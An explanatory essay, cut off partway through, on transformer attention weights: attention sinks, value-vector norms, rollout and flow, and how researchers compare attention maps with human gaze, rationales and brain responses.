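# Attention weights and human meaning in language and vision-language models

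## What an attention weight is

Most current language models and many image models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer updates every vector by mixing in content from other tokens. Attention weights are numbers from 0 to 1 that set the proportions of the mix. Anyone with access to a model's internals can read these weights and display them as a heatmap over a sentence or a photograph. People often take the bright areas to be what the model found meaningful, without asking whether a heatmap shows what a word means to the model or what it means to us.

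Researchers described these maps in human terms before the transformer existed. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) trained a network that writes a caption for a photograph one word at a time, and for each word computes a weight for each of 196 locations in a 14 by 14 grid. They enlarged the grid of weights sixteenfold, smoothed it and laid it over the picture. They wrote that the network learned to "fix its gaze on salient objects" and that its maps matched human intuition very strongly. Their evidence was a set of example pictures; they did not measure where people look. They also added a training penalty that pushed the network to spread its attention evenly over the picture in the course of a caption, so some of the pattern came from the designers.

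### From scores to weights

In the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for translation, every token's vector yields three further vectors through multiplication with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. To find how much token A draws on token B, the model takes the dot product of A's query and B's key, that is, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A high score means that A will draw heavily on B. B's value vector is the content that it passes on. For all tokens at once the computation is

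$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, one row for each token. $K^{T}$ is $K$ with rows and columns exchanged, so $QK^{T}$ contains one score for every pair of tokens. The number $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key vector. In each row, softmax raises $e$ to the power of every score and divides each result by the row's total, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. Multiplying by $V$ then gives each token a weighted sum of value vectors.

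Suppose a token can attend to three positions: the first token of the text, "cat" and "dog". Its scores for them, after division by $\sqrt{d}$, are 4, 1 and 0.

| Position | Scaled score $s$ | $e^{s}$ | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| first token | 4 | 54.60 | 0.936 |
| "cat" | 1 | 2.72 | 0.047 |
| "dog" | 0 | 1.00 | 0.017 |

The token receives 0.936 of the first token's value vector, 0.047 of the one for "cat" and 0.017 of the one for "dog". The ratio between two weights depends only on the difference between their scores, so "cat" gets $e^{1}$, or about 2.7 times, what "dog" gets. But each individual weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. If the first token's score rises, the weights on "cat" and "dog" both fall even though their own scores haven't changed. In trained models, the first token often takes a large share of the weight whatever its content, and is then called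 an attention sink.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ has a large effect on the weights. With $d=64$, the value in the original transformer, the scaled scores above come from dot products of 32, 8 and 0. Applying softmax directly to those would give "cat" a weight of about four in a hundred billion. Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that if the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so typical scores grow with $d$. They suspected that very large scores push softmax into a region where the gradients used to train the network almost vanish.

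A layer runs this computation several times in parallel, in units called attention heads. Each head has its own query, key and value matrices, and so its own set of weights. The layer joins the heads' outputs and passes them through one more matrix. The original model had eight heads in each attention block, with six layers in the encoder, which processes the source sentence, and six in the decoder, which writes the translation. After attention, a feed-forward network transforms each position separately, and attention weights do not measure this transformation.

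Vaswani and colleagues tested whether using several heads helped by training variants of the model with the total computation held constant. The model scored 24.9 with one head, 25.8 with eight and 25.4 with 32 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. This is a simple case of ablation, which means removing or altering part of a model to see what depends on it. The results show that translation quality depends somewhat on the number of heads. The experiment did not test whether quality depends on the particular heads whose weights look sensible to a human reader, though Vaswani and colleagues did suggest that attention might make models easier to interpret, and printed examples of heads that appeared to follow the syntax of a sentence.

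### Weights as word alignment

The habit of reading attention as meaning began in machine translation. Earlier translation networks encoded the whole source sentence as a single vector of fixed length, and their output got worse as sentences got longer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced a model that kept one vector for each source word. For every French word it produced, the model's decoder computed a new weighted sum of the English vectors. Among models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised BLEU from 17.82 to 26.75.

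Their scores came from additive attention. A small feed-forward network, trained with the rest of the system, takes the decoder's current state and one source vector and returns a score. Softmax then turns the scores into weights, as in the example above. Dot-product attention replaces that network with a direct comparison of query and key. Vaswani and colleagues preferred it for engineering reasons unrelated to how people attend. It runs much faster and uses less memory on hardware built for multiplying matrices. A dot product measures the similarity of two learned projections, while the additive network can learn other relations between its inputs.

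Bahdanau and colleagues treated each weight as the probability that a given French word translates a given English one. In their plots, the network translated "European Economic Area" by first matching "zone" with "Area", skipping two words, and then working back one word at a time. For "the man", translated as "l'homme", it used both "the" and "man" to produce "l'". This makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the word that follows. They showed four sentences, three picked at random from sentences of moderate length without unknown words, and judged that the alignments agreed with intuition.

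The interpretation was based on only four plots, but it was reasonable because translation offers a way to check the weights. A bilingual reader knows that "zone" corresponds to "Area". There is no comparable way to check what "cat" should attend to in the ninth layer of a language model. Even in translation, the weights matched words only loosely. Each source vector came from networks that had processed the sentence in both directions, so the vector for "Area" already contained information about the neighbouring words.

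### Which positions can attend to which

Self-attention is attention in which the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares a token's starting vector to a dictionary entry that lists every sense of a word. Self-attention then uses neighbouring words, such as "river" or "deposit", to determine which sense of "bank" applies. The formula itself does not account for word order, so the model adds a position-dependent vector to each token's vector before the first layer.

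Models that generate text also need a causal mask, which stops a token from attending to later tokens. The model sets the scores for those later tokens to $-\infty$ before the softmax, and since $e^{-\infty}=0$, their weights become 0. If "dog" came after the current token in the example above, the weights would be 0.953, 0.047 and 0. A causal model therefore cannot use a later word to reinterpret an earlier one, at least not at the earlier word's own position.

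Cross-attention takes its queries from one sequence and its keys and values from another. The 2014 translation decoder worked this way, and so does the transformer decoder when it attends to the encoder's output.

The positions can also be patches of an image. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut an image into square patches, flattened the pixels of each patch into a vector, and multiplied it by a learned matrix to get a token for the transformer. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ with patches of side $P$ gives $HW/P^{2}$ positions, so a 224 by 224 pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. One extra position collects information for classifying the image. At the start of training, the position vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the model has to learn from its training images which patches lie next to each other.

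The smallest model in that paper has 12 layers of 12 heads. With 197 positions, each head computes 197 × 197 = 38,809 weights, so the whole model computes about 5.6 million for a single image. A heatmap displays only one row from one head, or some average over many, chosen by whoever made it.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes both images and text as input. In the usual design, described in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026), a projector connects an image encoder to a language model by mapping the encoder's patch vectors into the space of the word vectors. The language model then processes image and text tokens as one sequence under a causal mask, so if the image comes first, text tokens can attend to image tokens but not the reverse. Inside the image encoder, however, attention runs in both directions, as *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) points out.

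Other VLMs keep the image out of the text sequence and add separate cross-attention layers to the language model. These layers compare queries from the text with keys from the image. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) names ViLBERT, LXMERT and Flamingo as examples. In *CASA*, Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) argue for this design because inserted image tokens quickly use up memory and computation in long conversations with many images or in streaming video.

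How to read a heatmap depends on which weights sum to 1. In a separate cross-attention layer, the weights on the image sum to 1 by themselves. In a model that inserts image tokens among the text tokens, the image and text weights sum to 1 together. A heatmap scaled to its own brightest point looks equally vivid whether the image received 5% or 95% of a word's attention. The number of image tokens also limits the map's resolution. In Gemma 3, an open VLM from Google, the encoder divides an 896 by 896 pixel image into 4,096 patches and then averages them down to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). A map of the language model's attention to the image can therefore have at most 16 by 16 cells, even if it looks smooth when enlarged.

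### Human attention

Psychologists used the word "attention" before machine learning researchers did. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, defines it as "the flexible control of limited computational resources". In vision the limit is partly physical. Only the fovea, a small area of the retina, gives the sharpest detail, and the eye jumps several times a second to point it somewhere new, so each jump uses a limited resource. People can also attend to a place without moving their eyes, but this kind of attention is limited too. After a cue directs it to one spot, they do worse on a target that appears elsewhere. People also tend not to return straight away to places they have just looked at, so visual search unfolds over time and involves a kind of memory.

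A transformer computes the weights for all permitted positions at once, in many heads, rather than through such a sequence of looks. The rule that weights sum to 1 resembles a limited budget, but it applies separately to each position in each head. The image model above therefore has more than 28,000 such budgets for one picture. Kewenig, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) note in *Attention, not scale, drives human-AI alignment in multimodal language prediction* that nobody explicitly modelled the mechanism on human attention; its designers wanted parallel processing and good benchmark results.

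In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) found that captioning models spread their attention more widely than people did. They tracked the eyes of 49 people describing photographs and trained four models on the same tasks. On a grid of 196 patches, people's gaze was about as concentrated as if it had covered 18 patches in one task and 26 in the other, while the models' attention covered the equivalent of between 91 and 195. These maps combine all of a person's looks at a picture and all the words of a model's caption, so they don't show the order in which a person looked. Christian and colleagues observe that people have to explore a scene to discover what is worth mentioning. The model, by contrast, processes all 196 patches together.

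Lindsay finds a fairly good parallel between attention in image captioning models and human attention without eye movement, since both scale the response to a location up or down while the input stays the same. She sees less in common between self-attention and biological attention, because self-attention has no recurrence and no obvious signal from the current goal steers it. She thinks the nearest thing in psychology may be priming, which makes people recognise "doctor" faster after "hospital".

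Neuroscientists widely regard attention as the brain's way of selecting a meaningful subset of sensory input, according to *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating*. On that view, meaning is part of the definition of attention. The transformer's formula has no term for meaning, only dot products that training has adjusted to improve the model's output. The shared word is therefore no evidence of a shared process. But the results could still be similar, because training might well lead a model to give large weights to the same words and image regions that matter to people.

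Three questions remain. How closely does a model's attention match what people find meaningful? Does the match depend on the text a model learns from, the images added to that text, or something else in its design? And how should researchers measure the match, when there are millions of weights to choose from and only indirect signs of what people find meaningful, such as where they look?

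## Why a large weight need not mark meaningful content

A word can receive a large attention weight even when its content has little effect on the model. This can happen even within a single attention head, so a heatmap of attention weights is not a reliable map of meaning.

### Weights and value vectors

How much a token receives from a position depends on both the attention weight and the length, or norm, of that position's value vector. Suppose that in the earlier example the value vectors have norms of 0.1 for the first token and 5 for both "cat" and "dog".

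| Position | Attention weight | Norm of value vector | Size of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| first token | 0.936 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "cat" | 0.047 | 5 | 0.23 |
| "dog" | 0.017 | 5 | 0.09 |

"Cat" contributes the most to the attention output, even though its weight is a twentieth of the first token's. A heatmap of the weights would show only one bright cell, over the first token.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the contribution instead. For a token $i$ that attends to a token $j$, their measure is

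$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)\rVert, \qquad f(x_j)=(x_jW^{V}+b^{V})\,W^{O}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$. The expression in brackets is token $j$'s value vector, including a learned constant $b^{V}$, and $W^{O}$ is the head's part of the matrix that combines the heads. The measure includes $W^{O}$ because it can lengthen or shorten a value vector before it reaches token $i$.

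They applied the measure to BERT, a text encoder that learned by filling in masked words, on 992 extracts from Wikipedia. BERT's input contains a classification token at the start and a separator token after each passage. These tokens, along with full stops and commas, had very large weights but generally made small contributions. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and norm was −0.69, so larger weights tended to be offset by shorter vectors. For ordinary tokens it was −0.06, so there was no such systematic offset. Frequent words also had shorter vectors (the rank correlation between rarity and vector length was 0.75), while frequency had almost no relation to the weights (0.06). A map of weights therefore misses most of the reduction in how much frequent words such as "the" contribute.

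The norm measures a contribution's length but not its direction. Two long contributions can therefore cancel if they point in opposite directions, and a short one can change the output when two candidates score almost equally. The norm also measures only what a token receives, which later layers may not use.

### Attention sinks

Researchers identified the most extreme mismatch between attention weight and meaning while working on a memory problem. A language model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and this store grows throughout a long conversation. The obvious remedy is to keep only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried this on a book with Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, keeping 1,024 tokens. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token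 (1 is perfect), rose to 5,158. It was 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, and 5.60 when they replaced those first four tokens with four line breaks. The model needed some tokens at the start of the text, but their content hardly mattered. They coined the term attention sink for such positions.

Their explanation is that softmax gives a head no way to attend to nothing. Suppose "cat" and "dog" are both irrelevant to the current token and score −5 and −6. If they are the only positions available, softmax still gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, as it would for scores of 1 and 0, so the head would add a good deal of irrelevant content. If a first token scores 4, it gets more than 99.9% of the weight, and if its value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. Every later token in a causal model can attend to the first one, so the model can easily learn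 to use it this way. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key and value vectors are unusually short, but its key vector points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so it scores highly whatever the query. The key works as a constant bias and does not describe the token.

Removing a sink can change the output a lot even if the sink contributes almost nothing to it. If we delete the first token from the table above, the weight on "cat" rises from 0.047 to 0.731 and its contribution from 0.23 to about 3.7, because the sink had kept the other weights small. So a small contribution on the norm-based measure doesn't prove that a model can do without a position.

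Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, explain why keeping attention weights small is useful. After many layers of mixing, the tokens' vectors can become too alike to tell apart. They derive an upper bound on how much a small change to one input token can alter another token's final vector. The bound adds up all the paths between the two tokens through the layers, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it. Weight that goes to the first token is not available for those paths. The first token of a causal model can attend only to itself, so it never receives content from the others.

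One head in Google's Gemma 7B illustrates the mechanism. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that opens every text. In the example that Barbero and colleagues plot, the marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. They also changed one word of a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further through Gemma when they had removed the marker. This is good, though perhaps not conclusive, evidence that sinks limit mixing. When they removed the marker from small models trained with it always in first place, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, so some of the extra spread in Gemma may come from general damage to the model.

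Sinks are common in large models. Barbero and colleagues counted the heads that give the first token an average weight above 0.8. Such heads made up 46% of the 1,024 heads in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 78% of the 16,128 in the 405-billion version. Sinks also depend on the training set-up, since models trained on very short texts formed almost none.

Cropping the first token out of a heatmap doesn't remove every attention sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes other sinks, across 11 model families, that arise mainly in the middle layers and can disappear some layers later. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the circuit that produces sinks in GPT-2 and finds that each component is missing from at least one other model that still has sinks. A method that detects sinks in one model may therefore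 fail in another.

### Sinks in images

Vision transformers similarly store internal information in patches, often patches of plain background. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) introduced registers, extra learned tokens that carry no part of the image and give the model somewhere else to store it. Four registers add less than 2% to the computation, and they have since become routine in some designs. *ViT-5* (2026), a vision transformer that includes four by default, has visibly clearer attention maps than an older model, though its designers also credit a change in position encoding. Four may be more than necessary, since in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) a single constructed token reproduced most of the effect of four trained ones.

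Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that certain image patches in VLMs drew heavy attention whatever the word. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open VLM, the same irrelevant patches received heavy attention for both "knife" and "cup". Most such patches lay in the background. When they blocked the text tokens from attending to these patches, performance barely changed, but blocking the same number of random patches reduced it significantly.

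This seems to contradict the collapse that Xiao and colleagues saw. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. They studied ten current VLMs and counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times an equal share of the attention on the image and lay outside the object that the question was about. Seven models had strong sinks. In the four of these where every layer can attend to the whole text, the sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention on the image at the layer where they were strongest, but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output norm. When the researchers altered the sinks' keys so that they no longer attracted queries, the weight went back to the sink in the text, and accuracy changed by at most three points. The image sinks are dispensable in these models because the text sink can take their weight.

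Whether image sinks form seems to depend largely on the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an image encoder but use different language models, and sinks received 2% of the image attention in one and 24% in the other. A bright patch in a VLM's heatmap can therefore be due more to the language model than to the image.

Some sinks, though, do carry content. In Gemma-4, most layers attend only within a limited window, and the question is often too far from the start of the text to reach the usual sink, so image tokens take its place. Unlike other image sinks, these tokens have value vectors of ordinary size, and removing them changed the model's output substantially. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found both kinds of sink within single vision transformers. In the first kind, the sink's value vector is less than a fifth of the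 usual length and the head adds almost nothing. In the second, which they call broadcast, the value vector has a normal length and many positions receive the same content from it. The two look identical in an attention map, but setting the sinks' values to zero had little effect for the first kind and a clear effect for the second. Registers took over both roles, so they clean up attention maps over the image by moving the sinks out of it.

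### Designs that reduce sinks

If heads need a way to add nothing, designers can supply one. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. They trained 15-billion-parameter models with and without the gate on 400 billion tokens.

| Measure | Without gate | With gate |
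|---|---|---|
| Average attention on the first token | 46.7% | 4.8% |
| Largest activation, averaged over layers | 1,053 | 94 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 6.03 | 5.76 |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 58.8 | 60.8 |

Enlarging the ungated model in other ways helped less, with a best perplexity of 5.95. Some gate designs still left much of the attention on the first token, which received 30% when all heads shared one gate and 36% when the gate ignored the input. A model apparently avoids a sink only if each head can close for some tokens and stay open for others. Gating also helped when Qiu and colleagues extended the models to texts far longer than those in training. On RULER, a long-text benchmark, the score at 128,000 tokens was 58.8 with the gate and 31.7 without.

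These results refine the account by Barbero and colleagues. A model can evidently do without sinks if it can switch heads off another way. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) limits its claim to softmax models, on tasks where a head must act on a trigger and otherwise do nothing. Another option is to change the softmax. Xiao and colleagues tried adding 1 to the denominator, so that scores of −5 and −6 give weights of 0.007 and 0.002 instead of 0.73 and 0.27. This helped only partly in their small test model, which still relied on several initial tokens. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, also lists learned bias terms that absorb the surplus weight and changes to training that suppress extreme activations.

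A gated model isn't automatically easier to interpret. Each position contributes the gate times the weight times the value vector, and the gate averaged only 0.12 in the model above. A neat pattern of weights may therefore belong to a head whose gate is close to zero. In vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues found that gating removed the empty sinks but increased the broadcast ones.

### Mixing across layers

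Before the first layer, the position of "cat" contains only the word "cat". Each layer then adds content from other positions, so a large weight on that position in the ninth layer applies to a mixture of "cat" and the added content.

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two ways to trace attention weights back to the input words. In a two-layer causal model given the text "river bank", for example, "river" can attend only to itself. Suppose "bank" gives 0.8 to "river" and 0.2 to itself in layer 1, then 0.4 to "river" and 0.6 to itself in layer 2. From the layer 2 weights alone, "bank" appears to draw mostly on itself.

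Both methods start with the residual connection, which means that a layer adds its output to a token's existing vector and does not replace it. Abnar and Zuidema represent this by averaging each layer's weight matrix $W$ with the identity matrix $I$, as if half of every vector stayed where it was:

$$A=0.5\,W+0.5\,I$$

For "bank", the layer 1 weights become 0.4 on "river" and 0.6 on itself, and the layer 2 weights become 0.2 and 0.8. Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds the products. One path from "bank" to the input word "river" goes directly to "river" in layer 2 ($0.2\times1$). The other stays at "bank" in layer 2 and goes to "river" in layer 1 ($0.8\times0.4$). Together they give 0.52. The path from "bank" back to its own input word gives $0.8\times0.6=0.48$. For a whole model, this amounts to multiplying the layers' matrices together.

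Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from the top layer to a given word. A path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe. "River" gets 0.2 by the direct path and 0.4 by the other, for a total of 0.6, and "bank" also gets 0.6. The totals needn't sum to 1 because the method calculates each word separately.

| Measure for "bank" in layer 2 | "river" | "bank" |
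|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Rollout | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Flow | 0.60 | 0.60 |

From the same weights we get three different answers to which word matters more.

Abnar and Zuidema tested attention weights, rollout and flow on a six-layer encoder that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with an "unknown" token and compared the change in the prediction with the word's score on each measure. In the top layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for attention weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. This improvement seems large, but it came from a small model that had learned only this one task. They also tested DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on judging sentiment. There they used gradients to measure each word's importance, and all three correlations were between 0.09 and 0.14.

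Rollout relies on some false assumptions. It assumes that the share that stays in place is always one half, and it ignores value vectors. In the first table of this section, it would give the first token a score of 0.47, half its weight, although "cat" contributes more. The causal mask also biases rollout towards early words. In the example, "river" passes on only itself while "bank" passes on a mixture, so early words accumulate credit. Abnar and Zuidema warned that decoders need a correction for this. *AtMan* (2023), which presents a rival method, tested rollout on a generative model with images and found large artefacts at the last two patches. Flow has the same problems and requires a lot of computation. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that the computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling the text multiplies it by 16.

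Researchers still use rollout but make more modest claims about it. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies the original half-and-half formula to an image classifier and notes that the map does not depend on which class the model predicts. So a rollout map can't explain why a classifier predicted "scratch" rather than "dent". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats the result as a summary of how attention could pass content along, and explicitly not as a record of what happens to the tokens' vectors.

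### Averaging over heads

Rollout, as people usually run it, also averages the heads in each layer, as do most published heatmaps, and this can hide what a single head does. Suppose that one of twelve heads links a pronoun to its noun with a weight of 0.9 and gives the remaining 0.1 to the first token. The other eleven each give the first token 0.9 and the noun 0.02. The noun's average weight is then 0.09 and the first token's is 0.83, so the map no longer shows that one head linked the pronoun strongly to its noun.

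Real heads differ about as much as this. In DINOv2-L, a vision transformer, Fesser and colleagues found some heads that formed sinks for nearly 80% of images, next to heads that never did. Kang and colleagues found out what happens when an intervention ignores such differences. They moved weight from sinks to the other image tokens, and when they did this in every head, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer produce answers and scored zero on three benchmarks. When they did it only in heads that concentrate on the image, scores rose, on one benchmark from 31.1 to 33.7. (Zhang and colleagues, forcing weight onto the image in newer models, saw no gain in accuracy, so it is doubtful how general the improvement is.)

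One compromise is to weight the heads. *GMAR* (2025) does this inside rollout using gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in a head. Picking out single heads keeps more detail, but with hundreds or thousands to choose from, some will look sensible by chance, and it is tempting to pick those. Kang and colleagues selected heads without checking whether they attended to the "right" patch. They dropped heads that gave the image less than 0.2 of their weight and ranked the rest by how little of their image weight went to sinks.

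### Checks before comparing a map with people

A careful study of agreement between attention weights and human meaning first reports how much weight falls on the first token and other sinks. It then repeats the analysis with norm-weighted contributions, including the gate if the model has one. If different words or patches stand out in the two analyses, the weights alone can't support a claim about meaning.

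To identify sinks, researchers need a detector that works on the model they are studying. Zhang and colleagues compared six detectors and found that those based on the size of a token's vectors failed in some model families. The reliable detector measured whether an image token's key points in the same direction as the text sink's key, after subtracting the average image key. Before discarding a sink, researchers should also set its value vector to zero and check whether the output changes, since a broadcast sink may carry content that the model uses.

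For layers, part of the remedy is to word claims precisely. A weight in layer nine supports a claim about a position. Extending that claim to an input word requires further evidence, such as the word-replacement test that Abnar and Zuidema used, and rollout can suggest which words to replace. For heads, a study can report all of them, or choose some using one set of texts or images and score them on another.

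Zhang and colleagues used attention maps to decide which part of a picture to show a VLM again at higher resolution. With Qwen3-VL-8B, crops chosen from the original map missed the relevant object 78% of the time, compared with 10% for crops chosen from a map without sinks. Removing the sinks did not increase the weight on the object, which had ranked below them in the original map.

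## Human measures of meaning and how agreement is scored

After accounting for sinks and value vectors, researchers still need a human measure to compare attention maps with. Nobody can directly record what a person finds meaningful in a sentence or photograph, so researchers use stand-ins: grammatical relations that linguists annotate, words or regions that people mark as important, eye movements, and brain responses.

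Readers don't always look longest at the words that matter most to the meaning, as two invented sentences show. In "The mushrooms by the gate are not poisonous", the word "not" reverses the meaning, but readers often skip such short, common words because they can recognise them without looking straight at them. In "He hid the letter in the escritoire", most readers will dwell on "escritoire" because it is long and rare, although "desk" would have told them nearly the same thing.

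### Four stand-ins for meaning

A linguist who annotates the first sentence records that "mushrooms" is the subject of "poisonous" and that "not" modifies "poisonous". These links can be compared with attention weights, which also connect two positions. For example, we can check whether a head at "poisonous" gives its largest weight to "not". But the annotation doesn't rank words by importance, and "the" gets a link just as "not" does. Some annotation schemes also treat "in" as the main word of "in the escritoire" while others choose "escritoire", so the same attention weight can count as correct under one scheme and incorrect under another.

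A rationale is the set of words or regions that a person marks as the reason for a judgement. If we ask people whether the mushrooms are safe to eat, most will mark "not poisonous", so rationales capture the skipped "not" better than gaze does. But rationales depend on the question. If we ask where the mushrooms grow, people will mark "by the gate". People also give their reasons after making the judgement, and may not know what led them to it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats human explanations as stories people construct to justify what they did.

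People can also rate importance on a scale instead of marking what matters. Kewenig and colleagues asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how relevant a six-second film clip was for predicting a particular word. Because such a rating covers the whole clip and can't show which part of the picture mattered, they also asked 25 raters which kinds of content in short segments helped to predict the word. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.88 for objects and 0.71 for displayed emotions. They kept the 873 of 1,500 segments with the strongest agreement, which makes the human measure more reliable but leaves out the scenes whose meaning people dispute.

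Gaze has the advantage that readers don't have to explain anything. An eye tracker records fixations, which are pauses of the eye on one place, and saccades, which are the jumps between them. Fixation time mixes a word's importance with the effort of recognising it, so it can give "not" zero and "escritoire" the highest score in the sentence. Regressive saccades, which jump back to earlier text, come closer to recording a relation between two words. In *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) predicted how often readers jumped from each word to each earlier one. They note that these counts do not directly label which words matter to the meaning.

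Where people look in a picture also depends on the task. Christian and colleagues had one group describe a scene and another describe what a person in it was attending to. The two groups' average gaze maps for the same picture correlated at 0.66. Equipment also affects how precisely gaze can be measured. Kewenig and colleagues used webcams, with a typical calibration error of about 2 degrees of visual angle. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, take one degree as roughly the size of the fovea, so a webcam may not show which of two small neighbouring objects a person looked at.

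Brain responses are even harder to interpret. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind the brain activity that causes them. Wu and colleagues read the signal five seconds after each fixation began, by which time a reader has usually moved many words ahead. A response also may not concern meaning. When Christian and colleagues predicted fMRI responses to photographs, a simple map of edges predicted responses in early visual cortex better than the attention of the four models they had trained. Participants kept their eyes on the centre of each photograph and judged whether they had seen it before, which is a different task from deciding what is worth describing.

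### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. For example, if a model judges film reviews by counting exclamation marks, a faithful heatmap would highlight those marks, even though it would look silly. A heatmap that highlights "dull" and "lifeless" would convince most people but misrepresent the model.

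An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users trust the answers with the nicer-looking explanations, so they make better decisions, even though the highlighted tokens are unrelated to what the model computed.

They conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Human rationales are no better, because they record what a model ought to use. If a model gets an answer wrong for a bad reason, a faithful explanation should differ from the rationale.

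Agreement with people can still be a reason to look more closely. A model that reliably answers questions about the mushrooms must use "not" somehow. But an earlier layer may combine "not" with "poisonous" at the position of "poisonous", and a later head can then get the information from that position without putting any weight on "not".

The distinction matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that a plausible heatmap shows the model's reasoning. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises the same concern about doctors, and finds that most evaluations of language models' explanations of their own answers focus on plausibility.

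Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against expecting an explanation to be completely faithful to the model. Every explanation simplifies the model, so someone can always find an input on which it fails. They propose measuring how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. One counterexample therefore doesn't show that attention weights are useless as explanations.

Agreement with rationales measures plausibility. The term describes agreement with gaze or brain responses less well, because the readers were not shown a heatmap and asked whether it convinced them. Neither kind of agreement can establish faithfulness, because the evidence comes only from people and doesn't involve changing the model.

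### Comparing weights over words

Before scoring agreement, researchers must convert token-to-token attention weights into word-to-word weights. Wu and colleagues sum the weights that the pieces of a word receive and average over the pieces of the attending word. If the tokenizer splits "repaired" into "repair" and "ed", the attention "repaired" receives is the sum of the weights on those two pieces. Long and rare words tend to have more pieces, so this step can create a link between attention and word length.

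Suppose we have an attention weight and a reader's fixation time for each word in the invented sentence "Her brother then repaired it". We rank the weights and the times separately, from 1 for the smallest value to 5 for the largest.

| Word | Attention weight (rank) | Fixation in ms (rank) | Letters (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her | 0.05 (1) | 120 (2) | 3 (2) |
| brother | 0.40 (5) | 260 (4) | 7 (4) |
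| then | 0.10 (2) | 150 (3) | 4 (3) |
| repaired | 0.30 (4) | 310 (5) | 8 (5) |
| it | 0.15 (3) | 0 (1) | 2 (1) |

Spearman correlation compares only the ranks. With no ties it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of word $i$ and $n$ is the number of words. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. The differences between attention and fixation are −1, 1, −1, −1 and 2, so their squares add up to 8 and $\rho=1-48/120=0.6$.

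Word length gives exactly the same order as the fixations, so it scores 1.0 and predicts this reader better than the model does. Five words are also far too few to rule out chance. Of the 120 possible orders, 21 would score 0.6 or more, so a random order does this well about one time in six. Real studies average over many sentences, which reduces the role of chance but doesn't remove the effect of word length.

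Ranks discard the size of the differences. Jensen-Shannon divergence keeps them by comparing two distributions, $P$ and $Q$, that each sum to 1:

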